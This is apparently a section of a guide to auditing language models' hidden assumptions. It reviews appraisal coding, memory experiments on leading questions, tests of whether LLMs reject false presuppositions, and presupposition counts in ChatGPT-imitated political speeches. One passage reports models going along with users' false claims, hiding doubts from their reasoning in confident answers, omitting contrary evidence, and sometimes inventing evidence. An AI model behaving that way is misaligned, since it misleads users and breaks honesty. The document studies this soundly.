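|---|---|---|
| Affect | Feelings: happiness, security, satisfaction, desire | Tenants fear the new law. |
| Judgement: social esteem | How unusual, capable or determined people are | The council dithered. |
| Judgement: social sanction | How honest or ethical people are | Some landlords lied about repairs. |
| Appreciation | The appeal, design or worth of things, including policies | It is a well-designed plan. |

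Coders mark the words that express an evaluation and record its category, whether it is positive or negative, its target, and whether the view is the writer's or that of someone quoted. They also separate inscribed attitude, which the wording states openly, from invoked attitude, which the reader must infer. For example, "The landlord was heartless" is inscribed, while "The landlord doubled the rent a week after the funeral" invites the same judgement without using an evaluative word.

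Test sentences help with borderline cases. An expression of affect fits "they felt ... about it", a judgement fits "it was ... of them to do that", and an appreciation fits "they considered it ...". Some words fit more than one of these sentences, so the target often decides the category. "Fair" is a judgement in "a fair landlord" and an appreciation in "a fair rent".

Coders need context to judge the attitude in a sentence such as "Persistent calls for a rent freeze have slowed that work." "Persistent" could be a judgement of the campaigners' determination, usually a positive quality. But here the calls hold up a plan that the answer recommends, so most coders would probably mark the attitude as negative. "Slowed that work" is an invoked criticism, and it reads as criticism only to someone who wants the work to go ahead. Coders who disagree about whether the work is desirable may therefore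 code the sentence differently.

Ready-made lists of positive and negative words avoid such disagreements by classifying each word the same way in every context, but this causes many mistakes. *In Search of Meaning* (El-Haj, Rayson and colleagues, 2019) cites a test of a general-purpose list of negative words on company reports. Almost three-quarters of the words were not normally negative in a financial setting.

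A coding guide should define each category, with examples and rules for difficult cases, and the coders should practise on passages that don't count towards the results. At least two people then code the same passages independently, and the auditor calculates kappa before the coders discuss their differences. In a comparison of matched prompts, the auditor can also replace group names with neutral labels so that coders don't know which version they are reading, although other clues in the text will sometimes reveal it.

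The choice of passages limits what coders can learn from the counts. If they read only passages that contain "burdensome", they cannot tell how often the model criticizes regulation overall. To estimate that rate, they need a random sample of complete answers.

With such a sample, the auditor can compare how the model evaluates different groups of people. Suppose coders find 100 evaluations of tenants and 100 of landlords, with the same balance of positive and negative in each group. If 70 of the tenant evaluations concern feelings and 60 of the landlord evaluations concern competence, the model presents tenants mainly as people who suffer or hope and landlords mainly as people who get things done. Counting positive and negative words would not reveal that difference.

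### Reporting the audit

An audit report should give readers enough detail to repeat the audit, including the prompts, the system prompt, the model version and settings, and the dates of collection. It should also state how many answers the auditor collected for each prompt and which were discarded, such as refusals. For the statistics, it should identify the reference corpus and give the formulas, the thresholds and the size of any prior. For the coding, it should include the guide, the number of coders, and kappa with the counts used to calculate it.

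Findings are easiest to interpret when reported as numbers of prompts. For example, "answers to 31 of 100 prompts presupposed that rent control had failed, and answers to 4 presupposed that it had worked" is more informative than a total of 85 presuppositions in 100,000 words. The auditor can estimate a margin of error by repeatedly drawing 100 prompts at random from the original 100, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the result each time. The report should also list assumptions that the auditor looked for and did not find, because readers may otherwise suspect that it contains only findings that fitted the auditor's expectations.

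The auditor should publish the model's answers themselves where privacy and licences permit. El-Haj and colleagues complain that most studies of financial language do not release their corpora, which makes the studies hard to replicate or build on. The problem is worse for model text. A newspaper archive will still exist in ten years, but if a company withdraws a model, nobody can generate its answers again.

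## Experiments on how readers and models treat assumptions presented as given

Discourse analysts often argue that readers don't scrutinize what a text presupposes. Psychologists have tested this since the 1970s, usually by including a false detail in a question about a film and checking later whether people remember it as real. Researchers now run a similar test on language models by putting a false assumption into a question and recording whether the response disputes it.

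### Leading questions and memory

In *Leading Questions and the Eyewitness Report* (1975), the psychologist Elizabeth Loftus reported four experiments with a total of 490 people. In one, 150 students watched a video of a car accident. The video contained no barn, but half of the students then answered a question about how fast a white sports car was going "when it passed the barn". The other half answered the same question without the mention of a barn. A week later, 13 of the 75 students whose question had mentioned a barn said they had seen one, compared with 2 of the other 75.

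Presupposed numbers had a similar effect. Forty students watched eight demonstrators disrupt a class. Half then answered a question about "the four demonstrators" and half a question about "the twelve demonstrators". A week later, the first group estimated an average of 6.4 demonstrators and the second 8.9. Only a tenth of each group repeated the number from their question, and the difference remained when Loftus excluded those students.

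Loftus also tested whether simply mentioning an object could plant it in memory. After watching a film shot from inside a car, 50 students answered questions with false presuppositions, such as "Did you see the children getting on the school bus?" Another 50 answered direct questions, such as whether they had seen a school bus, and a control group of 50 answered neither kind. A week later, all 150 answered the direct questions about five things that were not in the film. The "yes" rate was 29 percent after false presuppositions, 16 percent after direct questions and 8 percent in the control group. The difference between the direct-question group and the control group was not statistically significant.

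These effects are large for such small changes in wording, but people were far from automatically accepting assumptions presented as given. Of the 75 students whose question presupposed a barn, 62 later said they had not seen one.

Loftus's questions came from an experimenter with no apparent reason to mislead anyone. Dodd and Bradshaw (1980) varied the source of the questions in *Leading Questions and Memory: Pragmatic Constraints*. In their first experiment, 106 students saw slides of a staged collision and filled in a questionnaire. Two days later they answered questions about four objects that had not been in the slides. Students whose first questionnaire presupposed the objects "remembered" an average of 0.94 of the four, compared with 0.43 in a control group. When the instructions attributed the same questions to a lawyer for the driver who caused the accident, the average was 0.54.

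The second experiment, with 111 high school students, used a witness statement containing three false presuppositions. Students "remembered" an average of 1.11 of them when the witness was a bystander and 0.78 when the witness was the driver at fault, compared with 0.58 in the control group. In both experiments, the result for the suspect source did not differ significantly from the control group's. With about 37 people in each group, however, the tests could easily have missed a small remaining effect.

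A chatbot has no obvious stake in rent control, so readers may treat it more like the bystander than the lawyer. If so, a warning that a model tends to favour one side might partly protect them, but neither experiment tested this.

### Presupposing compared with asserting

To show that presupposition itself causes an effect, an experiment has to compare it with an assertion of the same content. Many well-known studies lack this comparison. In the Moses illusion, for example, people who read "How many animals of each type did Moses take on the Ark?" often answer "two", although they know the story is about Noah. The original 1981 experiment had no version that asserted the error.

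*Presupposition: accepted information or embraced beliefs?* (Giunta, Roccaforte and colleagues, 2025) identifies a related weakness in Loftus's school bus questions. A question about children getting on a bus directs attention to the children, while a question about whether there was a bus directs it to the bus. People may therefore notice more easily that the bus is an error when asked about it directly, whatever effect presupposition has.

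In one experiment, 86 Italian speakers watched a cartoon about a cat and then judged recorded sentences as true or false, or answered "I don't know". Six of the 20 sentences contained a false detail. One version of a sentence presupposed the detail ("The cat did not like the combs", when there were no combs), and another asserted it ("There were combs, and the cat didn't like them"). A correct answer scored 1, "I don't know" scored 0 and a wrong answer scored −1. For definite descriptions such as "the combs", presupposing the false detail rather than asserting it lowered the average score by about 0.3. The reduction was almost the same when the speaker stressed the presupposed words, so the emphasis did not help listeners catch the mistake.

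The results a week later were less clear. This time everyone judged plain assertions of the six false details. If a detail had first appeared in a temporal clause, such as "When the cat scratches its nose", the average score was 0.22 to 0.24 lower than if it had first been asserted. For definite descriptions, the reduction was 0.18 (not statistically significant) when the presupposed words had been unstressed and 0.02 when they had been stressed.

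Other experiments have found no advantage for presupposition over assertion. Peters, Çapar and colleagues (2025), in *The weight of words*, gave 200 people five short stories, each of which either asserted or presupposed a claim, and asked them to rate how true the claim was. Readers found claims presupposed by factive verbs such as "realize", or by counterfactual conditionals, about as credible as asserted claims, but found claims presupposed by words such as "again" and "anymore" less credible. The data were about 696 times as likely if that last difference existed as if it did not (a Bayes factor of about 696). People who knew something about the topic were less likely to accept false information in either form. Miller and Kissine, in *Common Ground updates do not depend on how information is conveyed*, found no difference between the two forms in a test of recognition memory.

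The results may disagree partly because the tasks differed. The people who watched the cartoon had seen the evidence and could catch an error, whereas most readers of the Nazca story had nothing to check the claims against. Presupposition may make people less likely to notice a conflict with what they know, without making an unfamiliar claim more believable. If that is right, the phrase "the failure of rent control" most misleads readers who know enough to object but are not paying attention to that part of the sentence. Readers who know nothing about rent control might just as readily believe a plain assertion that it failed.

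### Reading effort, persuasion and repetition

Measurements of processing effort do not neatly fit a common explanation for the misleading effect, which is that readers process presupposed content less deeply because the writer marks it as settled. In EEG experiments, which record electrical activity in the brain, Viviana Masia, Filippo Domaneschi and colleagues found that new information took more effort to process when presupposed than when asserted. Readers also slow down when they have to accommodate new presupposed content. In an eye-tracking experiment in German, they spent an average of 3.8 seconds on a sentence with a factive verb when the presupposed content was new, compared with 2.6 seconds when the previous sentence had already supplied it.

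However, readers may spend the extra time fitting a new assumption into the text without asking whether it is true. This time rules out the idea that readers skip over presuppositions, but it does not show that they evaluate them.

The eye-tracking experiment was one of three that also measured persuasion, with 124, 83 and 76 participants. People rated advertisements or political statements on seven-point scales. When the preceding sentence had not already supported the presupposed content, adding "too" to an advertisement raised its rating by 0.23 points, adding "again" raised it by 0.33, and replacing a verb such as "believe" with a factive verb raised the rating of a political statement by 0.59. When the preceding sentence had supported that content, "too" and the factive verbs made no significant difference, and "again" lowered ratings by 0.26.

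These results support the idea that new presuppositions persuade, but with two qualifications. Participants rated how persuasive a message seemed, not whether it changed their own opinion. Comparing the verbs also doesn't show whether presupposing a claim persuades more than asserting it. "The minister believes that women earn less" attributes a view to the minister, while "The minister knows that women earn less" also commits the writer to it. The higher rating may come from that commitment rather than from the presupposition.

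When a model makes the same assumption in many answers, readers may also find it more believable, because people tend to judge a statement as truer if they have met it before, which psychologists call the truth effect. *"Questioning" the truth effect* (Mattavelli, Bianchi and Motterlini, 2025) reports three preregistered experiments, the first with 100 people, in which reading unfamiliar claims as questions reduced the effect but did not remove it. The experiments did not concern presuppositions, but they suggest that repetition can make even a claim the text leaves open more credible.

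### Opinion shifts from model text

Text from a slanted model can change people's opinions. In a 2023 experiment by Maurice Jakesch and colleagues, 1,506 people wrote about whether social media is good for society. The researchers gave some people a writing assistant built on the language model GPT-3 and set up to favour one side. Its suggestions affected both what people wrote and the opinions they reported in a survey afterwards.

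This experiment did not isolate unstated content as the cause. Suggested text can contain open arguments, selected facts and evaluative wording alongside presuppositions, and people may also persuade themselves by writing in favour of a view. A test of presupposition alone would need at least three versions of the same answer: one that asserts that rent control failed, one that presupposes it, and one that omits the claim. If the presupposing version shifted opinions more than the asserting version, the difference would be due to how the text presented the claim. If both shifted opinions equally, the presupposed claim would still matter to an auditor, because a fact-checker is more likely to miss it than an asserted one.

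### Loaded questions to language models

Users' questions to a model can also contain assumptions. If someone asks a chatbot why rent control failed and the chatbot answers without objecting, its answer repeats the assumption that rent control failed. The user may take this as confirmation. If the user asked for an article, its readers will encounter the assumption without seeing the question it came from.

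Lachenmaier, Sieker and Zarrieß (2025), in *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know*, tested language models with German questions about political parties. They took 38 policy claims from an official voting-advice tool for the 2024 European elections, which records whether each party agrees with each claim. For four parties, they wrote direct questions about whether a party holds a position and loaded questions that presuppose the opposite of its real position. For example, the far-right AfD favoured permanent border controls within the European Union, and one loaded question asked whether voters resented the fact that it did not.

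The 294 direct questions tested the models' knowledge. The correct answer was "yes" for half of them and "no" for the other half, so a model that always answered "yes" would get only half right. The 882 loaded questions tested whether the models would reject a false assumption. Each model answered every question three times, which gave 2,646 answers to loaded questions per model. Seven annotators marked whether each of these answers rejected the false assumption, accepted it, or was too imprecise to tell. An answer that the model lacked the necessary knowledge counted as a rejection.

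| Model | Direct: correct when answer is "yes" | Direct: correct when answer is "no" | Loaded: rejected | Loaded: imprecise | Loaded: accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 89.5% | 63.6% | 38.1% | 20.5% | 41.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 52.7% | 50.2% | 20.7% | 48.1% | 31.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 80.1% | 43.1% | 10.4% | 25.5% | 64.1% |

Lack of knowledge explains some of the failures. Llama did barely better than guessing on the direct questions, so it often had no sound basis for an objection. GPT-4o did much better on them, but even when it answered all six direct questions related to a loaded question correctly, it rejected the false assumption all three times in only 53 percent of cases.

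GPT-4o and Mistral were also much more accurate when the correct answer was "yes". Lachenmaier and colleagues compare this with how people avoid open contradiction to spare others embarrassment. The pattern fits that comparison but does not show why the models agree. The tendency to object also varied by party. GPT-4o rejected false claims about the AfD more readily than its knowledge would predict, which may reflect a political slant or a general tendency to challenge controversial claims.

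All three models date from 2024, and two are small. The loaded questions also used only factive verbs as triggers, so the rejection rates may not hold for other wordings. A companion study, *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High* (Sieker, Lachenmaier and Zarrieß, 2025), examined how linguistic factors such as the type of trigger and the construction around it affect models' responses. The models in that study also struggled to reject false presuppositions.

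### How the strength of a presupposition affects the answer

Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, might notice false assumptions more often than other models. In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) tested six models in December 2025, each both with reasoning on and with it off or set to the minimum. They turned about 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge into questions or requests at five levels of strength. The examples below are invented and use the false claim that Vienna has no public housing.

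| Level | What the user does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0: neutral | Asks without assuming anything | Does Vienna have any public housing? |
| 1: mild | Expresses a tentative belief | I think Vienna has no public housing. Is that right? |
| 2: unequivocal | Takes the claim as settled, often citing evidence | Why do official figures show that Vienna has no public housing? |
| 3: writing request | Asks for a text that supports the claim | Write an article explaining why Vienna has no public housing. |
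| 4: writing demand | Demands a text with evidence or citations | Write a report, citing official sources, that proves Vienna has no public housing. |

A language model judged whether each answer agreed with the claim, disagreed or stayed neutral. As a check, three people labelled 400 of the answers. The judge had an F1 score of 0.93 against their majority labels (F1 combines precision and recall). An answer is correct if it disagrees with a false claim or agrees with a true one. The next table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the five levels.

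| Model | False claims, reasoning off or minimal | False claims, reasoning on | True claims, reasoning off or minimal | True claims, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 45.1 | 58.1 | 64.2 | 75.1 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 54.7 | 67.2 | 76.8 | 69.8 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 59.7 | 66.3 | 80.0 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 63.3 | 68.3 | 74.3 | 74.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71.6 | 73.2 | 70.4 | 82.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.6 | 73.7 | 87.2 | 86.2 |

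With reasoning on, the models left between 26 and 42 percent of false claims unchallenged. These averages understate the problem for strongly worded requests because they include level 0, where the user assumes nothing. At level 4, the range was 37 to 70 percent. Some of the answers that left a claim unchallenged were neutral about it.

The levels cover more than presupposition in the linguist's sense. "I think Vienna has no public housing" states a belief and does not presuppose that the belief is true. Levels 3 and 4 also ask the model to write in support of a claim, which changes the task as well as the wording. A model that complies may be following an instruction, as it would if asked to argue one side of a debate. The rise in agreement from level 0 to level 4 therefore combines the effect of the assumption with the effect of the request.

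A rejection rate for false claims means little unless the test also includes true ones, because a model that objected to everything would score 100 percent. Reasoning made Qwen 3 8B better at challenging false claims but worse at accepting true ones, which suggests that part of its improvement came from a greater tendency to disagree. Gemini 2.5 Flash improved on both with reasoning. Lachenmaier and colleagues also collected answers to loaded questions with true presuppositions, but did not analyse them.

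Some of the health claims were neither clearly true nor clearly false, so the correct response to them was neutral. With reasoning on, the models responded neutrally to these claims in only 4 to 18 percent of cases. GPT-OSS 20B's rate fell from 26 percent without reasoning to 8 percent with it. This matters for audits of values because a contestable assumption, such as the view that rent control failed, is usually closer to one of these claims than to a clearly false one. A model may become better at correcting errors but also more likely to take sides on questions that the evidence doesn't settle.

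Sathyanathan and colleagues also read 240 answers in which GPT-OSS 20B and Qwen 3 32B supported false claims, along with the reasoning that preceded them. In 57 percent of cases, the models expressed uncertainty in their reasoning. In 43 percent, they selected supporting information, left out contrary evidence or misrepresented facts. About 12 percent contained invented evidence, nearly always in response to levels 3 and 4. A confident final answer could therefore leave out doubts that the model had expressed in its reasoning.

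### Planted assumptions as a method

In all these tests, the experimenters plant an assumption they know is false. Annotators who read the answers about the AfD therefore only had to judge how the model responded to that assumption. They did not have to find it or decide whether it was contestable, which probably helped them agree (the average kappa between pairs of annotators was 0.72). With free text, coders must first find the assumptions and then agree on what they are.

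Planting assumptions in questions also lets an experimenter change one thing at a time. Asking the model directly whether an assumption is true can show whether it failed to object out of ignorance, and planting true assumptions can show whether it objects too often. If an assumption is contestable, an auditor can plant opposing versions of it. Suppose a model objects to "Why did rent control fail?" in 10 of 50 answers and to "Why did rent control succeed?" in 35 of 50. The auditor can see that the model more readily accepts that rent control failed, without having to decide whether it did. Someone would still have to check whether the evidence justified the difference.

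The method's main limitation is that it tests only assumptions the experimenter thought of. The questions about German parties came from a tool that helps voters choose between parties, so they covered issues that were already in dispute. They were unlikely to include assumptions that every party shared, and naturalized assumptions are often shared in this way.

These tests also measure how a model responds to a user's assumptions, which is different from what it assumes unprompted. A model could challenge every loaded question about rent control and still write "the failure of rent control" when asked a neutral question about housing.

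Planting assumptions can, however, help an auditor estimate what share of them a method for reading free text finds. The auditor could add 40 contestable presuppositions to a set of model answers and ask analysts who don't know where they are to find them. If the analysts found 30, their recall for the planted items would be 75 percent. Their recall for the text's own assumptions might be lower, because somebody would already have recognized every planted item as contestable.

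## Corpus studies of presuppositions in model-written speeches

Two studies have counted presuppositions in model-written text. *Politicians vs ChatGPT* (Garassino, Masia and colleagues, 2024) compared French and Italian politicians' speeches with imitations by ChatGPT-3.5. *ChatGPT for President! Presupposed content in politicians versus GPT-generated texts* (Garassino, Brocca and Masia, 2025) repeated the comparison with ChatGPT-4. Both studies counted potentially manipulative presuppositions (PMPs), which present contestable content as if speaker and audience already shared it, and found them more often in the model's speeches than in the politicians' own.

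### The speeches and the prompts

Each study used two speeches by each of four politicians and two imitations of each politician. The speeches dealt mainly with immigration and the European Union.

| | 2024 study | 2025 study |
|---|---|---|
| Model | ChatGPT-3.5 | ChatGPT-4 |
| Date of model texts | 1 July 2023 | February 2024 |
| French politicians | Emmanuel Macron, Marine Le Pen | Emmanuel Macron, Marine Le Pen |
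| Italian politicians | Nicola Zingaretti, Giorgia Meloni | Elly Schlein, Giorgia Meloni |
| Politicians' text | 43,443 characters | 43,097 characters |
| Model text | 28,012 characters | 29,553 characters |
| PMPs in both sets of text | 388 | 278 |

The researchers wrote their prompts in English and asked for speeches in French or Italian. In 2023 they told ChatGPT to imagine it was a named politician at a rally in a particular place and year, and gave it a few lines of a real speech to continue. They also asked it to "be persuasive and specific" and told it which points to emphasize. For Zingaretti, leader of Italy's centre-left Democratic Party, these included the importance of the European Union to the Italian economy. The prompt for ChatGPT-4 kept the role and the opening lines, named a topic and set a length, but did not ask the model to be persuasive.

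The second study is only partly a fresh test, because six of its eight human speeches are apparently the same extracts used in the first. The lengths of the speeches by Macron, Le Pen and Meloni match across the two studies to within two characters. Schlein's two speeches and the eight model texts are new.

### The coding scheme

The coders first looked for presuppositions with questionable content and ignored the rest. Garassino and colleagues illustrate the distinction with two phrases from IMPAQTS, a corpus of Italian political speeches. One politician mentioned the absence of international tourism during the 2020 lockdowns, which statistics could confirm. Another mentioned Italians' lack of freedom, which the researchers consider more a slogan than a fact.

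The coders then gave each PMP two labels. The first was its trigger, such as a definite description or a change-of-state verb. The researchers counted verbs such as "regain", "build" and "defend" as change-of-state verbs, as well as "stop" and "continue". The second was its discourse function, meaning what the speaker uses it to do. The four functions are illustrated here with lines from the politicians' own speeches.

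| Function | Definition | Example | Presupposed content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criticism | An attack on other politicians or parties | Meloni promises to demolish "the Euromonster". | There is a Euromonster. |
| Self-praise | Praise for the speaker or the speaker's side | Macron promises to continue his side's work for disabled people. | His side has already been doing this work. |
| Praise of others | Praise for other people, including supporters | Le Pen is happy to be in such a patriotic mining district. | The district is very patriotic. |
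| Stance-taking | An opinion or attitude on an issue | Zingaretti wants to get the country back on track. | The country is off track. |

Zingaretti's line also sounds like criticism. In the 2024 codebook, however, only explicit attacks on political rivals counted as criticism, while implicit criticism of unspecified targets counted as stance-taking. A speaker who complains without naming anyone therefore scores low on criticism, and the researchers found that ChatGPT often wrote this way. The distinction is hard to apply. In 2025 Garassino and colleagues gave Schlein's complaint that "they" had abolished the only tool against poverty as an example of stance-taking, although it seems to attack her opponents.

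### What the studies found

In the 2024 study, PMPs were more frequent in the imitations of all four politicians once the researchers adjusted for length. The imitations contained more than half of the 388 PMPs in only 5,179 words, compared with 8,178 words in the politicians' speeches, so ChatGPT-3.5 used more than 37 PMPs per 1,000 words and the politicians fewer than 24. The chi-squared test, with three degrees of freedom, appears to compare how the PMPs were divided among the four politicians in each set, not whether the model used more overall. Four comparisons that all have the same direction are weak evidence by themselves, since four fair coin tosses all match one time in eight.

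ChatGPT-4 also used PMPs more often than the politicians. In both studies, the politicians' most common trigger was definite descriptions, while the model's was change-of-state verbs. In 2025 the researchers analysed 77 definite descriptions from the politicians (about 1.8 per thousand characters) and 33 from ChatGPT-4 (about 1.1), so the model's higher total came mainly from its verbs.

Both models used PMPs mostly for stance-taking, while the politicians also used many for criticism. Cramér's V measures the strength of such a difference on a scale from 0 (none) to 1. For a comparison of two sources it is:

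V = √(χ² / n)

Here χ² is the chi-squared statistic and n is the number of PMPs. The 2024 study had a χ² of 49.19 and 388 PMPs, which gives 0.36. The March 2025 preprint of the second study also reports 0.36, but its χ² of 62.38 and 278 PMPs give about 0.47. If that χ² and PMP count are correct, ChatGPT-4 differed from the politicians more than ChatGPT-3.5 did.

The results for triggers and functions are related. Across both sources in the 2025 study, change-of-state verbs tended to express stances and definite descriptions to express criticism (V = 0.56). A writer who avoids attacking opponents has less use for phrases like "the Euromonster", so less criticism would by itself reduce the number of definite descriptions.

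The politicians also differed from one another more than ChatGPT-4's imitations did. Stance-taking was the only common function in ChatGPT-4's speeches, whichever politician it imitated. ChatGPT-3.5 varied slightly more. Its imitation of Macron used self-praise almost as often as stance-taking, much as Macron did, possibly because the lines in the prompt were full of self-praise. But criticism was not similarly frequent in one of its Meloni speeches, even though the lines in that prompt were full of it.

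Repeated phrases explain part of the pattern. ChatGPT-3.5 included a promise to "build a better future", with small variations, in its speeches for all four politicians. ChatGPT-4 often used the same verb for different politicians but changed its object to suit the party. It called for a Europe that defends its borders when writing as Le Pen, and defended an open, multicultural Europe when writing as Schlein. The politicians' own speeches used "defend" with more varied objects.

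### Two presuppositions unpacked

Speaking as Meloni, ChatGPT-3.5 wrote, "It is time to regain control of our destiny." The verb "regain" presupposes that the speaker's group once had control and lost it, and "our destiny" presupposes that it has a shared destiny. The loss survives the projection test, since "Is it time to regain control of our destiny?" and "It is not yet time to regain control of our destiny" both still suggest that control has been lost. The sentence doesn't specify who took it, but an audience at a Meloni rally might think of the European Union.

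In a speech for Le Pen, ChatGPT-4 used the phrase "the continuation of an immigration policy that is out of control". As a noun phrase, it does not assert anything, but it presupposes that France has such a policy and had it before, whatever the rest of the sentence says about the policy's effects. The second presupposition comes from "continuation", just as it would from the verb "continue". The phrase also describes the policy as out of control, so someone who disputes only the policy's effects leaves that judgement unchallenged.

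Garassino and colleagues expected nouns that describe events, such as "continuation" and "rise", to be especially common among PMPs because they can turn a disputed claim into the topic of a sentence. But these nouns made up only 27 percent of the definite descriptions from both the politicians and the model.

### Agreement between the coders

Two authors independently labelled the triggers and functions in each study's texts. Their kappas in the 2025 study were as follows.

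| Speaker | Trigger, politician | Trigger, model | Function, politician | Function, model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Le Pen | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Macron | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.65 |
| Meloni | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| Schlein | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.43 | 0.65 |

Kappas in the 2024 study ranged from 0.83 to 1.00 for triggers and from 0.52 to 0.85 for functions. The high values for triggers are unsurprising, because coders can classify most triggers by grammar once they know which passage to label, whereas for functions they must judge the speaker's purpose. Some methodologists consider a kappa of about 0.67 enough only for tentative conclusions, and just 6 of the 16 function kappas in the two studies reach that level.

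Kappa can understate agreement when one label dominates, so both studies also report Gwet's AC1, which is less sensitive to this problem. For ChatGPT-4's versions of Macron and Schlein, the AC1 for function was 0.96, so the coders must have given the same label to nearly every passage. For the real Macron and Schlein, it was only 0.57 and 0.59. The coders did disagree about function in those two politicians' speeches, which make up half of the human comparison.

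None of these values covers the first step, finding the PMPs. Each coder made a list, and passages on both lists went straight into the dataset. The coders discussed the others and discarded any they could not agree on. In 2025 they also discarded passages when they could not agree on the function. Neither paper gives an agreement index for the first step or the number of discarded passages. The 2024 paper explains that the coders marked only PMPs and did not label the remaining presuppositions as harmless, so they lacked the complete set of "yes" and "no" decisions needed to calculate kappa.

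This step matters most for an audit because it determines the frequency of PMPs, the main result of both studies. The coders decide here whether a text presupposes something and whether the content is contestable. Suppose one coder lists 200 passages, the other lists 180, and 120 are on both lists. After discussion, the final count could be anything from 120 to 260. If the coders count doubtful cases more readily for one source than for the other, they can create or hide a difference in frequency. Neither paper mentions concealing from the coders which texts a model had written, and in 2025 the researchers expected to find more PMPs in the model's texts.

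The totals suggest that this is a practical problem. The two studies covered almost the same amount of text and apparently shared six speeches, but the second found 110 fewer PMPs. ChatGPT-4 may have used fewer than ChatGPT-3.5, or Schlein fewer than Zingaretti. The coding may also have become stricter, since one of the two coders had changed and the second study added a round of discards. The published totals are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

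The coders could have measured their agreement in the first step in two simple ways. They could have reported how many passages were on each list and how many were on both, which doesn't require counting harmless presuppositions. They could also have divided the texts into sentences, each marked every sentence "yes" or "no", and calculated kappa. The later kappas are probably higher than they would be for a new text, because the coders had already removed the passages they found hardest to classify as PMPs.

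### Verbs that may not be triggers

In 2025 the researchers searched for six pairs of French and Italian verbs and counted the uses that conveyed a PMP. Some of these verbs may not presuppose the content that makes them interesting.

| Verb (in English) | ChatGPT-4 | Politicians |
|---|---|---|
| Defend | 12 | 10 |
| Protect | 10 | 0 |
| Build | 14 | 6 |
| Reinforce | 7 | 1 |
| Put in place, put at the centre | 2 | 1 |
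| Promote | 6 | 0 |
| Total | 51 | 18 |

The totals correspond to about 1.7 uses per thousand characters for ChatGPT-4 and 0.4 for the politicians. (The preprint describes its rates as per thousand words, but they match the character counts.)

"We must defend our borders" suggests that the borders are under threat, which is contestable. But "Must we defend our borders?" leaves open whether there is a threat, and "We do not need to defend our borders" suggests, if anything, that there isn't one. By contrast, "We do not need to stop the subsidies" still suggests that there are subsidies. All three sentences with "defend" imply that the country has borders, which nobody disputes. "Protect" behaves in much the same way. The suggestion of a threat still matters to someone auditing values, but it seems closer to an implicature or a value assumption than to a presupposition.

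"Build" is a harder case. "Will the city build a bridge there?" normally suggests that no bridge exists there yet, so the verb can presuppose something about the present. But when a speaker promises to build a better future, the verb presupposes only that the better future has not arrived, which few people in any party would dispute. A count of PMPs should exclude such slogans unless the context adds something more contentious.

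Without "defend" and "protect", the totals in the table would be 29 for ChatGPT-4 and 8 for the politicians, so the model would still use the other verbs more often. The effect on the overall result is less clear. The count of 278 PMPs would fall by 32, including 22 from the model, which would narrow the gap in frequency between the model and the politicians. The 2024 paper describes survival under negation as a distinctive feature of presuppositions, but neither paper reports applying that test to each passage. The researchers put the corpora and annotated data for the 2025 study online, so others could apply the test and recalculate the results.

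### What imitations reveal about a model's defaults

The politician a model is asked to imitate largely determines what it presupposes in a speech. When ChatGPT wrote as Le Pen that immigration policy was out of control, it was following the researchers' instructions. As Zingaretti, it called for a future based on solidarity, equality and justice. Neither speech shows what the model would assume if someone simply asked it about immigration. The prompts also included opening lines from real speeches, which gave ChatGPT some of the politicians' own assumptions to continue.

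A trait is better evidence of a default if it stays the same across opposing roles or conflicts with the assigned role. The avoidance of explicit criticism meets both conditions. It appeared in imitations of politicians from opposing parties, and it persisted in the Meloni speech even though the prompt contained several critical PMPs. Garassino and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's efforts to make GPT-4 less adversarial may be responsible, but they could not check this without access to the training data. ChatGPT-3.5 showed the same tendency, so any explanation specific to GPT-4 would be incomplete.

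ChatGPT also favors phrases such as "build a better future" in every role, but this may be typical of the genre. Politicians use such phrases too, perhaps mostly near the end of a speech. The researchers shortened the politicians' speeches to make the lengths more similar, whereas ChatGPT wrote its texts to a length of a few thousand characters. If the researchers cut rousing conclusions from the human speeches but the model's texts included them, the editing would partly explain the difference in slogans.

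In the 2024 study, the researchers also told the model to be persuasive, which complicates the results. When they left this instruction out in 2025, PMPs remained more frequent in the model's texts, so the difference doesn't depend on it. But the model had also changed, so comparing the two studies can't show how much the instruction contributed. Each study also had only eight model texts and no repeated answers to the same prompt, so the studies can't separate the model's habits from chance variation between runs. A better test of the model's defaults would include requests for a speech by an unnamed candidate and ordinary questions about the same topic.

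### Ordinary answers and newer models

No one appears to have published a count of presuppositions in chatbots' ordinary answers, in model-written text in languages other than French and Italian, or in text from models released in 2025 or 2026. Work on newer models, such as Sathyanathan and colleagues' study, concerns assumptions in users' questions.

Some related studies cover English text but measure features other than presuppositions. *Could generative AI become a ghostwriter for the US president?* compares speeches by GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and DeepSeek-v3 with those of presidents from Reagan to Biden. The models often used "we", and their sentences were longer on average than the presidents'. *Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?* (2026) compares 1,500 pairs of human and model-written persuasive texts on 196 linguistic features.

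*Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra, 2026) is the closest study to an audit of everyday answers. It simulated 6,000 conversations with five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, based on Reddit questions about marketing, politics, mental health and general knowledge. Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the five models, then labelled persuasive techniques in the answers. It found at least one in 7,654 of 7,657 answers, compared with 63 percent of 372 human replies on Reddit. The most common was an appeal to logic, in 69 percent of the models' answers. That category includes ordinary reasoning, which almost any helpful explanation contains, so the near-universal rate is weak evidence of hidden values.

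Their comparison of default answers with answers from models told to persuade is more useful here. Framing appeared in 34 percent of default answers, and the instruction to persuade raised that share by 18 percentage points. The share of answers that encouraged users to reflect fell by about 18 points, to 4 percent. These techniques are not presuppositions, but such large shifts are a reason not to treat the speeches from the 2023 prompt as examples of how ChatGPT normally writes.

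Extending the presupposition counts to ordinary answers would also require different labels. A chatbot explaining housing policy has no party to praise or rivals to attack, so nearly all of its PMPs would count as stance-taking. Recording what each PMP takes for granted and which side of a dispute it favours would be more informative. "The failure of rent control" and "the success of rent control" have the same trigger and function in the existing scheme, although they express opposite views.

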